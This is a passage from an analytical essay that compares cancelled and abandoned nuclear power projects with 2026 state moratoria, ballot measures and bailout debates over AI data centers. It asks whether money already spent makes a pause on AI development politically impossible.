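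By 1983 the region had more electricity than it needed. The consortium had cancelled Projects 4 and 5 the year before and stopped work on 1 and 3. The 88 utilities had promised to pay whether or not the plants were finished, but in June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the utilities in that state had no legal authority to make that promise. Financial History (2022) explains that the utilities had agreed to buy a plant's "capability", not electricity, and so had guaranteed bonds for something they did not own. In August the utilities withheld the money for the next interest payment, and the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

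The bondholders bore most of the loss. They sued the consortium, the utilities, the engineers and others. One law firm that had advised the consortium settled for $7.25 million, which its insurers were to pay (Los Angeles Times (1987)). Hagens Berman's *Washington Public Power Supply System Securities Litigation*, from the lawyers who represented the bondholders, puts the total at $700 million from more than 200 defendants:

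$700 million ÷ $2.25 billion = 31 percent

The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* gives a recovery of only about 10 cents on the dollar. This lower figure may include the decades of interest bondholders were owed. By either figure, they lost more than two-thirds of what they lent.

By contrast, Bonneville's customers kept paying for the bonds on Projects 1 and 3 after the consortium formally cancelled those plants in 1994. Neither pair of plants ever ran, so who lost money depended on whether the guarantee was valid. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion does not have the same flaw, because a company can normally guarantee another's debts. But lenders to AI projects may also find out only in court whether a guarantee is enforceable.

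The SEC (1988), the US securities regulator, told Congress in a letter that this was the largest default of publicly issued securities in history. It was still small relative to the economy, at about 0.06 percent of GDP, compared with 0.09 percent for the Hyperion bonds alone. Construction of the plants did not resume after the lenders' losses, but the consortium survived and still supplies electricity under the name Energy Northwest.

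### Shoreham, finished and never used

In 1965, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, that would cost no more than $75 million. By the time it received a construction permit in 1973, it had enlarged the design and raised the estimate to $560 million. The final cost was $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in borrowing costs, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996).

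Suffolk County, where the plant stood, came to oppose it and in 1983 withdrew from evacuation planning. Without an evacuation plan, LILCO could not easily get a full license. LILCO went ahead with low-power tests in August 1985, which made the plant radioactive and therefore more expensive to dismantle, but did not prevent its closure. The Chernobyl disaster happened in April 1986, and that July the state legislature created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority, with the power to take over LILCO and close Shoreham.

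Governor Mario Cuomo and LILCO reached a settlement in 1988 and revised it the next year. LILCO agreed never to run the plant. In return, the state let it raise rates by about 5 percent a year for three years, with further increases likely, so that it could recover its investment and borrow normally again. Federal regulators granted the plant a full operating license in April 1989, after LILCO had agreed not to run it.

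State regulators had already ruled that mismanagement caused $1.4 billion of the cost, which shareholders had to absorb. Customers became responsible for the other $4.2 billion, spread over 40 years, and for about $965 million in closure, property and dismantling costs:

Shareholders: $1.4 billion ÷ $6.565 billion = 21 percent

Customers: $5.165 billion ÷ $6.565 billion = 79 percent

Shareholders also went without dividends for five years, though they benefited from a tax deduction. LILCO valued the missed dividends at about $1 billion. In 1994 the average household paid $424 for Shoreham, almost a third of its electricity bill. The power authority later bought most of LILCO's electric system, including the plant, and Newsday calculated that customers would finish paying for the purchase at the end of 2026.

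LILCO stopped resisting the closure of Shoreham because it was compensated. The company was close to bankruptcy, and permission to charge customers for what it had spent was worth more to it than a plant it could not open. Many of the people who had demanded the closure then paid for it as customers. Long Island could also do without the plant because it had enough electricity. When the power authority considered converting Shoreham to gas in the early 1990s, state officials agreed with LILCO that the island would need no new capacity until 2005.

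The local school district, among those who depended most on the plant because of the taxes it paid, challenged the closure before federal regulators together with a pro-nuclear group of scientists and engineers. In June 1992 their lawyer submitted a settlement that dealt with the payments the power authority would make in place of property taxes (McGranery 1992). In 1995 the authority budgeted $61.3 million for these payments. The district was far too small to outvote the rest of Long Island, but it could bargain over the terms.

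### Zwentendorf, rejected by 30,000 votes

Austria finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1976. It had cost 5.2 billion schillings, or almost €380 million, and more than 200 specialists were ready to run it. Employers' organizations and trade unions wanted it to open. But opposition had grown into a national movement of perhaps 500,000 people, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats did not want to take sole responsibility, according to Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998). Kreisky called a referendum for November 5, 1978, and hinted that he would resign if he lost.

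| Vote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Against opening | 1,606,308 | 50.5 percent |
| For opening | 1,576,839 | 49.5 percent |

Turnout was 64.1 percent, and the plant would have opened if 15,000 people had changed sides. Some voters may have cared more about Kreisky than about reactors, because the conservative opposition saw a chance to weaken him. He stayed in office and won his largest victory the next year.

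The owners, eight Austrian energy companies, could not believe the result was final. They kept most of the staff and maintained the plant for seven years, in case politicians changed their minds. This was a reasonable gamble because the vote had been so close. Jungle World reports that the total cost had reached 14 billion schillings by March 1985, when the owners gave up. That was nearly three times the cost of construction. A coal and gas plant opened nearby soon afterwards, and many of the technicians moved there.

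### Germany closes working reactors

Germany went further than Austria and closed reactors that had been earning money for decades. A law of 2002 gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government increased those amounts, which added about 12 years to the average plant's life. Then an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. The government shut the eight oldest reactors almost immediately. That summer parliament withdrew the extension and set closing dates for the other nine, the last of them in 2022. (An energy crisis delayed the final three closures until April 2023.)

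The owners argued that this amounted to expropriation. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but found that it partly violated the right to property (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). Some companies could not use up their 2002 allowances before the closing dates, and some had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension. The court also held that the allowances were not property in their own right (*Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, 2016). Parliament tried to fix the law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) ruled that the fix was inadequate. Clean Energy Wire points out that the court did not criticize the decision to leave nuclear power in either ruling.

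In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, and the companies ended their lawsuits. DW reported about €1.42 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. Most of RWE's share came from a price per unit of lost electricity, according to the environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium):

25.9 million megawatt-hours × €33.22 = €860 million

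The companies had reportedly claimed about €19 billion and received roughly an eighth of it. The payment was lower partly because the government did not have to buy back the 12 extra years, which the owners had held for only a few months, and partly because nine reactors could run for up to 11 more years. The payment does not include what customers spent on replacement power, or the pollution from the coal plants that supplied some of it.

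### Why France kept its reactors

France responded to the oil embargo by ordering many reactors from 1974. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built them to a few standard designs. Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of French electricity in 1980 and three-quarters by 1990. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* calls France the nation most committed to nuclear power, though the nuclear share of its electricity has since declined.

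The money already spent is a weak explanation for continued construction, because French governments abandoned projects that had cost a great deal. In the late 1990s Prime Minister Lionel Jospin, who governed with the Greens, closed Superphénix, an experimental reactor that had cost tens of billions of francs and could still run. President François Mitterrand also cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after fierce local protests, but construction had not begun.

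Dependence on nuclear power explains the later years better. In 2010 German reactors supplied a little over a fifth of the country's electricity, so replacing them was difficult but possible. France would have had to replace more than three times that share. A 2015 French law called for cutting nuclear power's share of electricity to 50 percent by 2025. The government postponed the target by ten years when it became clear that meeting it would require more fossil-fuel plants, and parliament dropped it in 2023.

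But France was much less dependent on nuclear power when Mitterrand took office in 1981, when it supplied somewhat over a third of the country's electricity. He had promised to slow the program but kept most of it. The Communists in his government, the largest union at EDF and the main opposition parties all supported nuclear power, and French local authorities had no veto like the one Suffolk County used against Shoreham. EDF could also borrow with state backing. When demand fell short of forecasts, it promoted electric heating and exported electricity, whereas American utilities had cancelled plants. France therefore seems to have finished its reactors because of politics and public finance, and to have kept them because it had come to depend on them.

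### What separated the survivors

| Plants | State when the decision came | Need for the power | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 American reactors, 1972–1982 | 82 not begun, 18 under construction | Lower than forecast | Investors, customers, taxpayers | Cancelled |
| Washington Projects 4 and 5 | Under construction | Low | Mostly bondholders | Cancelled |
| Shoreham | Finished | Low | Mostly customers | Never opened |
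| Zwentendorf | Finished | Replaceable | Eight energy companies | Never opened |
| German reactors | Running | Replaceable over time | Owners, with €2.4 billion from taxpayers | Closed |
| 47 American reactors | Approved by 1976 | Often lower than forecast | Mostly customers | Finished |
| French reactors | Under construction or running | High by the 1980s | State utility and its customers | Mostly kept |

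The nuclear executive whom Arkes and Blumer quoted, who trusted in "a million tons of steel and concrete", was right about most plants. Utilities finished 47 reactors because less was left to pay as the work advanced, even though they often needed the reactors less than they had expected. But he overlooked that a plant can still be abandoned if its output is no longer needed or its owner is not allowed to sell it. Shoreham and Zwentendorf were abandoned after they were fully built, and their regions had other sources of electricity.

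On this evidence, a fall in demand would do more than any law to stop AI construction. Falling demand ended most nuclear projects, but in 2026 customers were competing for chips. If demand fell, developers would probably drop planned campuses first, then those that still needed most of their equipment. Finished campuses would be cheap to run and hard to replace for as long as customers wanted them.

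Governments closed finished plants only when enough voters feared them, and an accident could quickly spread that fear. Germany shut eight reactors within days of the disaster at Fukushima, about 9,000 kilometers away, although its government had promised a few months earlier to let them run longer. France closed no reactors in response, and American utilities kept running nearly all of theirs after Three Mile Island.

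## Has the spending protected AI from restriction so far?

Past spending has not stopped American voters and state governments from restricting planned data centers. In 2026 New York blocked large new ones for up to a year, Texas froze approvals for connecting them to the grid, and voters favored restriction in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The federal government, by contrast, has helped companies build, and the bill for a national moratorium has not become law. The state and local limits apply to new projects and don't close working data centers or cap training, so they test the lock-in claim only where owners have the least to lose.

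### Federal support for building

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, says AI companies want to become "too big to fail", a banking term for a company whose collapse would do so much damage that the government would rescue it. AI Now argues that companies chose to improve AI mainly by building ever larger models, which only a few firms can afford. Those firms now make up so much of the stock market that a crash in AI would hurt investors everywhere. The government, which treats AI as vital to national security, subsidizes the construction, and the public pays for years through taxes and electricity bills.

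Most of this argument concerns who controls AI rather than whether anyone can slow it down. A cap on training could leave the same few firms dominant. But the point about the stock market applies to a pause, because a legislator who fears a crash has a reason to vote against anything that might start one.

In June 2026 AI Now's co-director told the Senate Banking Committee that a bailout of the AI industry was "arguably already underway" (West 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Her examples include a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft's data centers, another $1 billion of AI funding in the 2025 tax and spending law, and federal land for new sites. The two sums equal about 0.3 percent of American AI investment in 2026. Both also subsidize expansion, whereas a bailout rescues a firm that cannot pay its debts. Faster permits may be worth more to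 the companies than the money. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran 2026) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to speed up approvals for data centers.

Governments also subsidize projects before anyone has spent much on them. Congress began giving land and 30-year loans to the builders of the transcontinental railroad in 1862 (Brookings, *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*, 2025), and the line was not finished until 1869. Such support is evidence that a government wants the result, but not that earlier spending has trapped it.

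OpenAI briefly asked for something closer to a rescue in November 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for the borrowing that pays for AI infrastructure. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers repay the lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. After public criticism, Friar said she had meant that government and industry should each play their part, and chief executive Sam Altman distanced himself from the idea. On November 6 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "There will be no federal bailout for AI". The blog Moon of Alabama reproduced his post in *Executive Order Provides For Bailout Of Overextended AI Companies* (2025).

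A guarantee would have given the government a financial stake in avoiding a pause. Suppose the Treasury guaranteed $100 billion of data center loans, and a pause left the borrowers able to repay only $60 billion. The Treasury would lose $40 billion and the lenders would lose nothing. Lenders would have less reason to fight the pause, as with Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, but the officials deciding on it would have more reason to reject it. OpenAI withdrew the suggestion, so this form of lock-in has not developed.

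### Does anyone expect a rescue?

The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Matthew Scherer, predicts that AI companies will ask for help more often and more urgently if their revenue falls short of their debts. The institute campaigns against monopolies, and Scherer thinks AI is a bubble. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *The AI Bubble, Financial Risk* (2026), he distinguished overt from covert bailouts, an idea he credits to the law professor Cheryl Block. The bank rescue of 2008 was overt, because everyone knew what it was for. A covert bailout suspends a rule that would otherwise let a company fail. Scherer's example is that regulators let struggling airlines merge after 2001, at passengers' expense.

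The distinction is useful, but people can stretch it to cover almost any law that helps an industry. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) applies it to a permitting bill that was before Congress in November. Easier permits help a company that still wants to build, but they do much less for one that has lost its customers and would need rescuing. That month, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. If companies and lenders believed such a promise, they would take fewer risks now.

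Economists do not agree that a rescue is likely. On November 12, 2026, Krugman discussed a possible crash with Furman and Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026) reports that Krugman forecast no new spending or tax cuts if a bust came within two years, because the White House and Congress could not agree on any. Furman declined to predict what President Trump would do, but noted that Trump had acted aggressively during the Covid pandemic and might want to sign stimulus checks. Such checks would support consumers but do little for the owners of unused data centers.

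The Federal Reserve could act without Congress. In *Warning*, Krugman notes growing talk that it should save the industry, but he argues that the dot-com bust showed it can't. Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper, but they don't create demand for a service that too few people are buying.

Market prices also suggest that investors are not counting on government help. *After the Bubble Bursts* (Krugman, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 the hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27 percent from their peak and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared. If bondholders had been sure that taxpayers would repay them, this insurance would have stayed cheap. The fall in share prices is weaker evidence, because governments often protect a company's lenders while letting its shareholders lose their money.

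### Recession as an argument against limits

Some officials argue that the economy now depends on AI spending, which is the simplest form of lock-in. Less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and added, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Tran puts the share at about 40 percent for 2025. Both figures are far above the roughly 20 percent that the Bank of Italy economists found after subtracting imports.

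An interviewer on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* told Senator Sanders that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied, "Maybe they should have thought about that before putting in massive amounts of money." Tangermann (2026) reported the conversation in December in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*. Sanders accepted that AI has a significant effect on the economy. He also said the companies' own leaders admit that the technology could be very dangerous and that they don't know where it is going.

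His reply makes sense as a message to investors. If a government spared every company that had spent enough, companies that feared a pause would have a reason to spend faster. But he offered nothing to an electrician or a retired saver who would also lose money and never chose to build anything. Sanders could also have disputed the premise, since a construction halt alone would probably not cause a recession. The question could also have meant closing data centers already in use, which would do much more damage.

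### What the states did

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. The moratorium covers new sites of at least 50 MW and lasts up to a year (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul chose to act by executive order (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The order is meant to protect the environment and the grid (ABC News, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*).

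The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt of capacity at Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs, and it equals less than 2 percent of a year's AI investment in the United States. Because New York gave up little, its moratorium is weaker evidence against lock-in than the same order would be in Virginia.

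Maine nearly became the first state to enact a moratorium. Both chambers of its legislature passed a bill, LD 307, but the governor vetoed it, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. Voters in Maine towns then approved three six-month moratoriums and one partial ban in November.

Texas is a harder test because developers want to build so much there. In August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state had audited them. About 1,800 projects were waiting for 474 gigawatts, with data centers making up some 90 percent of the total, according to Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*. At standard costs, the data centers would come to:

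474 × 0.9 × $41 billion = $17.5 trillion

That is far more than the $10.3 trillion Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the entire country through 2032, so most of these projects are still only plans. When the state asked 377 companies about their plans, 28 answered. The bank Morgan Stanley expected the audit to delay projects without reducing demand much. Even so, Abbott was willing to delay an industry offering to spend enormous sums in his state.

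Other governors have changed their minds. Tran writes that Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Wes Moore of Maryland had all welcomed data centers, but proposed new conditions or an end to tax incentives as electricity bills rose. Unlike the people in Staw's experiment, who escalated their commitment, these governors pulled back from their own policies, probably because voters would have punished them for continuing.

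Tran also cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Between April and June 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, two-thirds of the projects it was following. The count does not separate cancelled projects from late ones, and a company that loses one site can look for another. The overall boom continued, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, reports that Moody's expected six large companies to spend close to $1 trillion in 2027. Local opposition has so far affected where and when companies build far more than the total amount they build.

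### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The counts below come from Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by the election reference site Ballotpedia:

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, usually on large ones | 12 | Approved |
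| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory vote for data centers | 7 | Defeated |
| Permission or terms for particular sites | 6 | Defeated |
| Review of large developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

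The side favoring restriction won 40 votes in November and lost only in Harwood. Nine of those wins were in nonbinding advisory votes. The same side had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. The cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, an eighth of the power a standard campus uses, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

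Towns that hold such votes are not typical, because a measure often reaches the ballot only after opponents have organized. But statewide polls also found majority opposition. In October, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, and in July, 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed having an AI data center in their own community. Ohio already has more than 200 data centers, so having them nearby does not seem to have made voters want more.

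Candidates who campaigned against data centers also did well. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium, and James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to oppose the state's tax exemption (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). But Democrats won almost everywhere that night and gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, so these candidates might have won without the issue. Their victories show that opposing data centers is politically safe, even in a state that hosts many of them.

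By April, an industry political fund called Leading the Future had raised $125 million to support candidates in these elections who favor rapid AI development. That is about 0.02 percent of the year's American AI investment, which fits the finding that companies usually spend little on politics compared with what they have at stake. Tran notes that the AI political funds mostly campaigned on innovation, regulation and foreign competition, while voters were worried about their bills.

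Before the elections, many investors expected the opposition to fade afterward and enough states to stay open to new projects, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*. Two weeks after the elections, Loudoun County voted to pause applications, an early sign that investors were wrong to expect the opposition to fade.

### The case against moratoria

Opposition to moratoria comes from the left as well as from business. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. It argues that the movement borrows homeowners' methods for keeping unwanted buildings out of their neighborhoods, and hopes to slow AI by depriving it of electricity. People support a moratorium because they dislike the concentration of wealth, but Jacobin expects one to make that concentration worse and to be unfair to other parts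 of the world. It wants democratic control over how AI develops.

Depp, writing on a website that favors free markets, argues that a ban on new data centers might concentrate wealth further. A ban makes existing data centers more valuable and favors companies large enough to wait, sue or move, so a policy aimed at the biggest technology firms might protect them from competitors. Supporters of a halt may still think it worthwhile if they care more about slowing AI than about who owns it.

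Depp argues more broadly, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that no official knows enough to decide where data centers should go or how to power them. High prices and long waits for grid connections give developers reason to use less electricity, pay for new power plants or choose another site. A ban stops this adjustment without adding any power plants or transformers. Depp would instead charge data centers for every cost they impose on the grid, require deposits from speculative applicants, and end special tax breaks. Utilities introduced at least 38 special tariffs for large customers between 2018 and early 2026.

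He also disputes how much data centers have raised electricity bills. The consulting firm E3 estimated that growth in peak demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of a recent increase in what the largest American grid operator pays to have enough capacity available. E3 attributed the rest to retired power plants, market rules and other causes. Depp acknowledges that an industry group paid for the report. An independent monitor, cited by Tran, attributed 70 percent of the increase, or $9.3 billion, to data centers.

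Depp expects that if one town rejects a data center, it will be built somewhere else, because demand for computing remains. Residents who object to noise or local water use still get what they want if the project moves to another state. Those who object to higher electricity bills gain little if it moves to a site on the same regional grid. For those who want to slow AI itself, the move defeats their purpose, and only a national or international limit would help.

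Neither argument depends on money already spent, since Jacobin and Depp could each have made their case before anyone had built an AI data center. Depp comes closest to a lock-in argument when he warns that a delay can wreck a project whose developer has already arranged land, equipment and customers. That loss is real but limited to projects under way.

### What voters object to

Voters who limited data centers were mostly motivated by concerns other than the dangers of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI as motives. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution. Tran also lists secrecy. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data center for more than a year before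 residents found out.

Companies can deal with many of these complaints without building less. Seven of them, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House to pay for the power plants and lines they need. Microsoft also promised to refuse local tax breaks and use less water. Morgan Stanley's analysts separate complaints that better design can fix, such as water use, from "societal objections" that it cannot. If most complaints are about design, cheaper electricity and quieter cooling might end much of the opposition, and support for a pause on safety grounds would have to come from elsewhere.

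Some of that support may exist. Tran cites polls in which about 60 percent of Trump voters worried about AI's rapid development and nearly 80 percent wanted more regulation. But people who want more regulation would not necessarily accept a cap on training, and no state has asked its voters about one. The 2026 votes are good evidence that large sums of money do not guarantee permission to build, but poor evidence of how a proposal to limit AI itself would fare.

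### Past spending, expected profits or China?

The federal government has not limited AI development in the way that states have limited construction, but past spending may not be the reason. Morgan Stanley expects no national moratorium because it would weaken the United States against China. The companies may also oppose limits because of profits they hope to make. These motives lead to different predictions:

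| Reason to resist a pause | Who should resist most | Which pause they should fight hardest | What should reduce their resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already invested | Owners of new, working data centers | An order to stop using them | Compensation, or time for the chips to age |
| Expected profits | Developers and chip designers, even with few assets | A long cap on training | Lower forecasts of AI revenue |
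| Rivalry with China | Officials responsible for security | Any limit that binds only the United States | A limit that China accepts and inspectors can check |

The timing suggests that rivalry with China was the original reason for federal support. AI Now wrote in 2025 that the United States had treated AI as central to its security for two years. The hyperscalers' yearly capital spending has more than doubled since then. That later spending can't have caused the policy, but it may now make the policy harder to reverse. Sacks's warning about recession is some evidence that it does.

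Anthropic's behavior is hard to explain by past spending alone. The company has commitments of $895 billion, yet as of April it was the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which funds groups backing candidates who favor AI safety measures. It has also asked Congress to give the government power to halt dangerous models. If committed money always made a company resist restriction, Anthropic would be among the strongest opponents. Its position fits better with the narrower claim that companies defend the income from what they already have. Anthropic has not asked the government to shut down the models it sells, and a rule on new models might hurt its rivals more.

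A cleaner comparison is between Nvidia, which owns relatively few data centers, and Amazon, which owns many. If both lobbied equally hard against a ban on new construction, expected profits would better explain their lobbying. If Amazon cared much less about that ban than about an order to close existing sites, it would probably be defending its quasi-rents from those sites.

A change of leadership can help identify the sunk cost fallacy. Hinojosa did not make Texas's promises to data center developers, so she should find them easier to abandon than Abbott did. But this test is already uncertain, because Abbott froze approvals himself, and because Hinojosa belongs to a different party and campaigned for a moratorium, which could also explain a change in policy.

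An offer of compensation would distinguish the motives for opposing restrictions more directly. Suppose Congress proposed to cap training and pay owners for the fall in their existing equipment's value. Owners who were protecting past investments should drop most of their opposition. Companies that hoped for much larger profits from future models would still fight the cap, and officials worried about China would object whether or not the owners were paid. If China agreed to the same cap and to inspections, and those officials still refused, rivalry would no longer explain their refusal.
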